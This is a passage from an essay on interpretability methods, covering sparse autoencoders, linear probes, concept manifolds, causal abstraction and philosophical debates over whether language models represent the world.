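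More data may not help to choose between explanations either. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with two states, u and v, each of which occurs half the time. In the first explanation, one concept always produces u and another always produces v. In the second, a concept that is present three quarters of the time produces u in two thirds of cases and v in the rest, while a rarer concept always produves v. Both explanations predict the same frequencies, but someone who observes v can be certain of the concept under the first and has even odds between two concepts under the second. Only an assumption about which explanations to allow can choose between them. Sparsity is one such assumption, and dictionaries A and B show that it can select a dictionary nobody would have chosen.

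### A theory of atomic features

A recent theory offers a more hopeful explanation of this instability. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that each of a model's representations is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of "atoms", and that existing autoencoders are often too small or too sparse to recover all the atoms. They prove that if the inputs cover enough combinations of atoms, any other dictionary that describes every representation exactly must use at least K directions for some inputs, and a dictionary with fewer directions than there are atoms must use at least 2K.

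Real autoencoders are too small to contain every atom, so Peng and colleagues also ask which ones a dictionary of size m will recover. An atom i that is active in a fraction pᵢ of inputs is certain to be among them if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant and T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms beyond the m most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more than the theorem promises.

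The theory also predicts that a sufficiently large dictionary will contain both broad latents and the narrow ones within them. This differs from Dorrell's prediction because the two theories concern different objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes every unit of activation, whereas the one Peng and colleagues study only caps the number of active latents. With a cap of two, dictionaries A and B are equally good for the three states in the table. But Peng and colleagues also allow the narrow feature to be stronger than the broad one, as in the state (1, 2). A can reconstruct this state with activations of 1 and 2, while B can't, because it would need activations of −1 and 2 and activations can't be negative.

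To test the theory, Peng and colleagues used 90 million texts to train autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector. Following Paulo and Belrose, they counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had matches in every larger autoencoder. When they trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave a median match of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so similarity between the collections probably doesn't fully explain the matches.

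They also found splitting that reversed in larger dictionaries. One of their tests concerned a latent for the initial letter "a":

| Share of inputs that activate the "a" latent, by first two letters | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 latents | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 latents | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, separate latents responded to most of the inputs that began with "ab", "ap" or "as", and the general latent was mostly inactive on them, much like the first latent of dictionary B. The largest dictionary had both the general latent and the separate ones. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest, so the cap on active latents was probably the main cause.

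This is the best evidence so far that many latents are more than artifacts of one dictionary's size or training data. But 41% to 74% of the directions had no match across collections, and all the comparisons were between autoencoders of the same type, which could share distortions. The tests also used embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues leave the token-by-token states inside a language model to future work.

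In those models, nobody knows the correct cap, and the choice can matter a great deal. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with a cap of 20, but only 23.4% with a cap of 50.

### States that depend on the preceding text

A standard autoencoder's training loss is a sum over states, with a separate term for each one. If someone shuffled all the tokens in the training data after computing their states, the loss would not change. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make this precise by treating the sparsity penalty as a prior probability for the codes. If the penalty for a code f is λR(f), a sequence of codes has the prior

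P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λR(f₁)) × … × exp(−λR(f_T))

This is a product with one factor per token, so it treats the codes as independent over time, with the same expected sparsity at every position.

Language-model states don't fit this description. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the 500 preceding states could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current state. The states also varied along more dimensions later in a text, where a fixed number of active latents may therefore be too small.

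Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each state into two parts:

sₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

A form of attention computes the code pₜ from the earlier states, and pₜ may have many active entries. The code nₜ is an ordinary sparse code for the rest of the state. Lubana and colleagues trained this two-code model and several standard autoencoders on a billion token states from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The two-code model explained 73% to 79% of the variance, depending on the type of text, and the best standard autoencoder explained 72% to 79%.

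The codes differed in how they were arranged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code's similarity to the slowly changing part of the model's states was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard codes. In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes, while the standard codes of any two tokens generally had little in common. In a separate set of simple children's-style stories, standard codes mostly grouped tokens by word. Lubana and colleagues also used Park and colleagues' random walks over a graph of words. Replacing the last token's position in the predictable code with that of another word changed the model's next prediction to match the graph for four of the nine words. None of the other codes they tested allowed such edits.

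These results show that standard autoencoders miss useful structure, but the word "assume" can overstate the problem. The loss allows neighbouring tokens with similar states to have similar codes, though training doesn't reward this. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their own method still assumes independence for the new part of each state. In a deeper layer of a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated, and they suggest that standard autoencoders may suit such layers better.

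### Concepts on curves

Some concepts may not have a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B's states for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours lie on smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved a state along the curve from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the curve affects the output.

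A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct such states. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle. Four latents with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct any point on the circle with at most two active. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because one small group of latents covers the whole shape. Seven latents, one for each day, can reconstruct the days with only one active at a time, which they call tiling. Sparsity favours tiling if the dictionary has room for it. The seven latents' labels would be accurate, but no single latent would show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders mix the two solutions, with some latents covering small regions and others overlapping redundantly.

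On artificial data made of known shapes, capture worked best when about 4 latents were active, the number the researchers had used in setting up the test. Capture was worse with fewer or more, but the researchers could still recover the shapes by finding groups of latents that strongly tended to activate together or to exclude each other.

Curves may also explain some of the variation between training runs. For a continuous circle, such as hue, the four directions could be rotated by 30 degrees and still reconstruct every point just as well. Two runs could therefore learn different latents without either being wrong. Changing a single latent may also push the state off the curve, which would explain why steering with one latent is often unreliable.

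Curved shapes are consistent with the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary directions can produce such shapes if the directions' activations vary together, and they found small groups of latents that trace out dates and colours. The disagreement is then about whether the direction or the whole shape is the better unit for explaining what the network does, and a good reconstruction doesn't settle it because it is compatible with both views.

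### Useful dictionaries and true ones

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept much of this criticism. Many latents respond to recognisable concepts, and changing a latent can alter the model's output, as the Golden Gate latent showed. A dictionary might be useful for finding concepts and changing outputs even if another training run would have produced a different one.

Sparse autoencoders are easier to justify for discovery than for control. In a 2025 paper, Peng, Movva, Kleinberg, Pierson and Garg recommend using them to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones. A probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to label, but a latent may suggest one. Bhalla and colleagues mention researchers who used an autoencoder to identify candidate biomarkers in an epigenetics model. Independent measurements can test such suggestions, so it doesn't matter much whether a second dictionary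 would also produce them.

When the target is already known, simpler methods can work better than sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark that tests ways to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between languages directly to the model's internal states scored 84.5, while the corresponding method using autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

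Good labels and successful steering are also weaker evidence about the network than they appear. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on randomised models could get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can change a model's answer through a route that is normally inactive, so a successful edit may not reveal how the model reaches its answer without the edit.

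Usefulness is therefore weak evidence for the much bolder view that networks are composed of such features. The strong feature hypothesis, as some call it, holds that every mechanism in a network works on directions that each have a specific function and meaning. Some parts of this could be false while others are true. The directions might be real but match no human concept, or a network might store a familiar concept as a curve or, as some small recurrent networks do, as a magnitude. A network could also behave as though it had a preference without having any feature that represents it. For example, a chess program that chooses moves by searching ahead may tend to attack early, although no part of it represents early attack as a goal.

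If the strong hypothesis were true, larger and better-tuned autoencoders should converge on one dictionary. Peng and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point, at least for embeddings. But dictionaries differ between runs and features can change meaning on new text, which is evidence against treating any current dictionary as the final one.

### Comparison with a linear probe

A sparse autoencoder assumes much more about the state than a linear probe does. The probe only needs a flat boundary between the values of one feature, and the rest of the state can have any structure, including curved or dense. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole state from a few directions in a fixed list.

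In another respect its assumptions are weaker, because it can reconstruct a state without giving any particular feature a latent of its own. If the reconstruction is exact, the score of a linear probe with weights w is

w·s + b = (w·c + b) + f₁(w·d₁) + … + fₘ(w·dₘ)

so anything a linear probe can read from the state, another can read from the code, with w·dᵢ as the weight on latent i. In dictionary B, the probe for S then has a weight of 1 on both latents and is never wrong. Absorption and splitting therefore harm the labels of single latents, not the information in the code as a whole. Real reconstructions do lose information, however. A feature that accounts for only 1% of a state's variance might disappear from the code, even if a probe on the original state could read it perfectly.

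| Requirement | Linear probe | Autoencoder, for reconstruction | Autoencoder, for reading a feature from one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter chooses the feature in advance | Yes | No | No |
| The whole state is a sum of a few directions | No | Yes | Yes |
| A flat boundary separates the feature's values | Yes | No | Yes |
| One latent is active exactly when the feature is present | No | No | Yes |

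Reading a feature from a single latent, as people do when they rely on its label, is the most demanding of the three. It doesn't require an isomorphism between states and features, because different states may still share a feature value. But wherever people use the label, the latent must be active in all the states where the feature is present and in no others. Sparse training doesn't ensure this, and in dictionary B it selects a latent that doesn't meet the condition.

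## From correspondence to representation

When a researcher labels a latent "Golden Gate Bridge", the label usually implies that the model *represents* the bridge, not just that the latent is active when the text mentions it. Researchers who use probes make similar claims. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to read places and dates from internal states. Their title, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, claims more than a probe can show.

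One popular account of representation in philosophy relies on structural correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) describes this as a mapping from internal states to external things under which relations among the states mirror relations among the things. The usual example is the rat's place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the layout of the surroundings. The relations can be of different kinds, as joint activity and spatial proximity are here.

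A probe for a yes-or-no feature needs only two groups of states that it can tell apart. A structural correspondence also requires the states to be arranged in the right way within and between groups. A complete, one-to-one structural correspondence would be an isomorphism, but those that researchers have measured in language models are partial.

### Colour words and perceived colour

Psychologists place colours in a three-dimensional space called CIELAB, where the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the states that colour words produce in three models trained only on text. They used the names that 51 people had each given to 330 colour chips, and kept the 18 most common. A word's position in CIELAB was the average position of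 the chips that people had given that name. To find its position in each model, they put the word into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting states.

Their more informative test doesn't fit any mapping. For every pair of colour words, it computes one similarity from the states and another from CIELAB, and then checks whether the two sets of similarities put the pairs in the same order. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ:

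τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

A τ of 1 means the same order throughout, and chance gives about 0. In these sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached 0.24 and 0.23. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.24 means the model and CIELAB agree on 62% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. The match was statistically significant, but not when the researchers shuffled the colours' positions. But fastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, also reached 0.23, and statistics of which words occur near each other reached 0.17.

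The other test fitted a linear map from the states to CIELAB. For the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, the share of variance it explained was 0.76 and 0.78 higher than in a control with shuffled colours. The match looks much closer on this test, which is easier than it seems. Each chip's vector was a weighted average of the vectors for the words people had used to name it, so a linear map that sends each word's vector to the typical position of its colour will put most chips in roughly the right place. With only 18 words, such a map exists for almost any set of vectors, which may be why the word statistics also scored at least 0.70.

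Abdou and colleagues consider complete isomorphism unlikely, because people use colour words for more than describing colours. Colour words that occur more often in fixed expressions, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched perceptual space less well.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the Llama-2 models and trained a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from the state at the last token of each name. They used the same method to predict the locations of places in the United States and in New York City, and the dates of historical figures, artistic works and newspaper headlines. Nonlinear probes were hardly any better.

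A high probe score does not show that the model has anything like a map. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no other information about location. A linear probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude from its training labels and use them to weight the directions. It would place every French town in the middle of France, which is accurate enough for a high score on a world map, even though the coordinates came from the labels and not from the model.

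To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole blocks, such as a country, a New York borough or a century, out of the training data. They measured error as the share of other items whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position was. This error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for a random one.

| Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters | World | United States | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
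|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| Error, block included in training | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.262 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| Error, block left out | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.433 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.200 |

The error for an unseen country more than doubled but stayed well below the error expected by chance. The probes tended to put the country in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned its own coordinates, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, such as continents and regions, could produce the same result. The date probes did much better on an unseen century, though this is an easier test because the training data still includes the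 centuries on either side.

More recently, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for shared structure between distant parts of one small Gemma 2 model. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, they compared 18 expressions for states of water, such as "ice" and "boiling water", with numerical temperatures. They computed a vector for each concept and took the differences between vectors, for example from "icy water" to "boiling water" and from 1 °C to 100 °C. The corresponding differences were almost at right angles (average cosine 0.07), so the two domains don't share a "warmer" direction. But the pattern of similarities among the water differences resembled the pattern among the temperature differences (rank correlation 0.62).

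This is good evidence that the model arranges the two domains alike, though the comparison is between internal states and other internal states, not the world. When Cowley and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two differences that share an endpoint are similar whatever the labels are. Half of the raw score would therefore have appeared without a real correspondence.

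### Newman's objection

The more general worry is that structural correspondences are too easy to find. Williams traces it back to at least 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not the relations themselves. Newman replied that any collection of things has any given structure, provided it contains the right number of things. So saying only that *some* relation among them has that structure tells us almost nothing about them except how many there are.

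Suppose a unit in a network has these activations for four cities:

| | Oslo | Paris | Rome | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

From highest activation to lowest, the cities are Paris, Cairo, Rome, Oslo. This doesn't match their order from north to south, which is Oslo, Paris, Rome, Cairo. But we can still create a correspondence by defining a new relation, "ahead of", as a list of pairs: Paris is ahead of Cairo, Rome and Oslo, Cairo is ahead of Rome and Oslo, and Rome is ahead of Oslo. The activations match this relation perfectly, and we could define a matching relation in the same way for any four distinct activations.

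Requiring a real relation such as "north of" does not prevent this. One could still choose the mapping to make the order right, by declaring that the activation of 0.9 stands for Oslo, 0.7 for Paris, 0.4 for Rome and 0.2 for Cairo. A match is informative only when the relation and the mapping are both fixed, because four activations can come in 24 orders and only one of them runs from north to south.

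The experiments on colours and places fix both the internal states and the external values they are compared with. For example, the state that counts as Oslo's is the one the word "Oslo" produces, and the city's latitude comes from an atlas. But a linear probe can still use any direction, and in a space of thousands of dimensions some direction will put almost any four states in the required order. Researchers can address this remaining freedom by testing on new examples, using control tasks and limiting the decoder's power.

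They can't fully answer Newman's objection, however. The four cities are also in order of average temperature, from coldest to warmest. If a unit's activations did decrease in order from Oslo to Cairo, they would match latitude and cold equally well, and adding more cities would only partly separate the two. A match with one structure doesn't exclude a match with others, so something else has to determine which one the state represents.

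### Aligning a random network with an algorithm

Many researchers hope that interventions will provide this extra evidence. A theory called causal abstraction provides a precise criterion. An algorithm's variables must correspond to parts of a network's state so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model must complete a sentence about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

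To test whether the network works this way, one looks for a reversible function φ that rewrites the state s as two lists of numbers, v for the variable and r for everything else. Let s* be the state for another sentence, in which the giver is the person named first:

φ(s) = (v, r) and φ(s*) = (v*, r*)

The researcher replaces v with v*, converts the result back into a state, and runs the rest of the network on it:

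s′ = φ⁻¹(v*, r)

If the network uses the algorithm, it should now output "Kristi". The score is the fraction of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Most researchers require φ to be linear, but the definition doesn't. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction on φ, a network matches every algorithm for its task under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
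2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues have proved a version of the second condition for transformers that generate text. When this condition holds, a sufficiently complicated φ can use the state to identify the exact input. The third condition ensures that some state always produces the output the algorithm calls for, so φ can be built to reach that state. The theorem establishes that such a φ exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

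Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained a linear φ and several flexible ones on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible φ, even models with random weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly, though they couldn't do the task. These models don't meet the fifth condition, so the result goes beyond what the theorem covers. Since a random network has no algorithm for choosing the right name, φ must have supplied it. The linear φ came close to a perfect score only once the largest model was fully trained.

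Testing φ on new kinds of input may help guard against this, since a φ that works on them is much harder to dismiss. The flexible φ failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences, so it had apparently learned something about particular names. Restricting φ to linear functions also helps, but it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, and even the linear φ sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

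Interventions require a choice about which φ to allow, just as probing does about decoders. A good score means little unless we know how flexible φ could be.

### Correspondences that explain success

Philosophers who accept structural accounts of representation have long known that correspondences are plentiful, so they usually require something more. Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. He divides this requirement into two conditions.

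The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Shea imagines neurons in a person's brain that differ slightly in hue. Someone could map the hues onto something in the person's surroundings, but no process in the brain responds to them, so they represent nothing. The match must also contribute to the system's success. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its states, the asteroids don't help explain why the frog catches flies.

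A language model trained on text raises a special difficulty because its inputs and outputs are all words. In a 2020 thought experiment, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can reply sensibly to a remark about coconuts, but they argue that it can't know what the word means, having never come across one. Some authors answer that the octopus could still acquire states whose structure mirrors the world. Williams points out that the states might mirror only the statistics of words, which in turn mirror the world.

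The colour results illustrate how hard it is to exclude this. Word statistics alone partly matched CIELAB, so a model that used only those statistics would also partly match perceived colour as a side effect, just as a copy of a map resembles the territory even if the copyist knows nothing about the place.

Which correspondence explains a model's success depends on what counts as success, and Williams takes this from the model's training. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and most people haven't heard. A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it answers "Warsaw", because that is still the most likely next word. For a model also trained on human ratings of helpfulness and honesty, "Warsaw" is a failure, because raters reward answers for being true. There is therefore a stronger case that models trained on ratings represent the world. But a model trained only to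 predict text might also represent the world in order to predict well, for instance by working out the real capital and then adjusting its answer to match what an uninformed speaker would say.

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish the two cases. Common word pairs don't always match the facts. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could adjust a layer's states to resemble the real relations more closely, then the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more. This is the right kind of test because it compares the rival correspondences directly. It would require edits that strengthen one correspondence without strengthening the other, and he cites no study that has done this.

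### Information, use and error

Other accounts begin with information instead of structure. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets out these criteria and partly disputes them.

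Yetman keeps the first two ideas but doesn't tie them to a particular task. A map of Toronto, for example, should help explain how its owner gets from any part of the city to any other, not just from the station to one shopping centre. He requires that the information enable *robust* behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and that the state be part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. He offers these conditions as sufficient for representation but doesn't claim they are necessary.

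An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which Yetman cites, illustrates what he means by robust. They gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and tested it on another. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations among colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36%. With randomly assigned names it scored 13%. The model can't have memorised the rotated pairs, so it probably used the relations, though the experiment doesn't identify the states involved.

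Yetman rejects the third criterion, which rests on the idea, also held by Shea, that accurate representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. But a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will fail reliably, and a driver who stays on the highways will succeed with a map that is wrong about every other road. Accuracy therefore explains nothing without an account of how the system uses the representation.

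This is a good objection to the motivation for the criterion, but it doesn't refute the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. Yetman's example meets the criterion because the driver's bad map is wrong about the side streets even if the driver never needs them. Researchers also need an account of when a state is wrong to interpret results such as the reversed scores that Lampinen and colleagues found. Those scores might come from states that misrepresent the truth or from states that correctly represent what the current role would assert.

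Chalmers holds that a theory of content should allow for error, but he does not treat the possibility of error as part of what gives a state its content. He distinguishes two kinds of principle for determining content. Information principles use what the state correlates with in the world, while use principles rely on the behaviour it produces. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

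| | Link between state and world | Does the system have to use the state? | Must error be possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Matching relations | Yes, and the match must explain success | Not a separate condition |
| Harding | Information | Yes, in a particular task | Yes |
| Yetman | Information, including matching relations | Yes, in robust behaviour related to the feature | No |
| Chalmers, on theories of content in general | Often information | Often, in combination with information | A test for the theory |

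A probe's accuracy is not enough to establish representation on any of these accounts, because it measures only the information that a simple decoder can extract. Williams requires the most, because he also wants to know which of several matching structures is explanatory.

### What interventions can and cannot show

Interventions are the obvious way to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why probe results need this support. A powerful probe could read the list of past moves from Othello-GPT's states, learn the rules of Othello from its own training, and work out the board. The probe would then be right about every square even if the network had no record of the board. The successful edits to Othello-GPT's board make this explanation of the probe's accuracy much less plausible.

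The evidence for relations between states is weaker than the evidence for single states. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some models get from a country to its capital by adding a vector. The vector they extracted from "Poland" and "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". This suggests that these models use the offset between a country and its capital. But adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and a model that is sensitive to this one offset may not be sensitive to distances between states in general.

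Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a map. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two models, then pushed each city's state towards or away from the position the probe associated with its true coordinates. Pushing the states away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in. Pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the states were already close to optimal. This shows that the models' answers depend on something along the directions in which the states were pushed. Williams objects that the experiment scored answers by their truth, although the models had learned only to predict text. Williams also objects that it didn't test whether disturbing the word statistics would harm performance as much.

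An edit can also work in one situation and fail in a closely related one. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave travel advice consistent with that location, as if it had acquired a new belief. But later work found that it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. A person with that belief could easily do this, so the edit had changed something narrower than a belief.

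Interventions can therefore show that a state affects the output, and can provide strong evidence that a probe's result is not an artifact of the probe itself. They don't by themselves show what the state represents. If two external features nearly always occur together, editing the state will usually have the effect we would expect whichever feature it represents.

### Bickhard's objection to encodingism

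Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, objects to correspondence theories at a more basic level. He calls the view that representation consists in correspondence "encodingism", and he and Loren Terveen criticised it at length in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995). Bickhard accepts that codes such as Morse exist, but he argues that representation in general can't work like them:

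1. A code has content only for someone who already knows what its elements stand for.
2. A correspondence is a relation between an internal state and an external thing, and an observer who has access to both can discover it.
3. The system itself can't compare the two, because its only access to the thing is through states such as this one.
4. An extra internal state that recorded the correspondence wouldn't help, because the system would also need to know what that state stood for.
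5. The correspondence therefore cannot be what makes the state represent something *for the system*.

Brette's criticism of neural codes rests on much the same point. Bickhard adds that a system with genuine representations must be able to discover when they are wrong, which it can't do if that requires comparing its state with the world from outside. In his theory, representation begins with anticipation. A system that expects a certain result from an action can discover its error without an observer when the result doesn't occur.

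A defender of use can reject the first premise as it applies to internal states. On Williams's account, if a rat's brain uses its place cells to plan a route, and their correspondence to places explains why the route works, that correspondence can help give the cells content even if neither the rat nor anyone else knows of it. This reply is strong if we talk about representation in order to explain behaviour. Bickhard can answer that the explanation also belongs to an observer. Evolution or training determines what counts as success, and the system has no more access to that history than it had to the external thing.

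Another reply appeals to the relations among internal states. These are inside the system, and its processing can respond to them, so less seems to depend on the observer. But Newman's objection applies here, because the same pattern of relations fits many things besides the intended one. Neither the system nor anyone else can determine from structure alone whether its states concern latitude or cold.

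Chalmers suggests that interpretability researchers can avoid much of the dispute by using a thinner notion of representation that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, and both facts help predict what it will do. This notion doesn't imply that the temperature means anything to the thermostat, but researchers don't need that claim for many practical purposes.

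Bickhard's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that correspondence is sufficient for content, but Williams, Harding and Yetman all deny that it is. The remaining dispute is whether correspondence and use are together enough, or whether the system must also be able to detect its own errors. A language model predicts the next token, and in training its predictions are corrected against the actual token. On Bickhard's theory that might give its states content, but most naturally content about text, since its predictions are only ever checked against text.

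This argument does not affect decoding, because the person who trains a probe is the observer described in the second premise, who has both the internal states and an independent list of labels. Even if Bickhard is right, the linear probes still explain 91% of the variance in the positions of places around the world, even on names they were not trained on. But the word "represent" in Gurnee and Tegmark's title would then need further defence.

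The same distinction applies to lie detectors. When we say that a model *knew* its answer was false, we attribute content to its internal states. A probe could flag every false answer without showing whether those states have that content.
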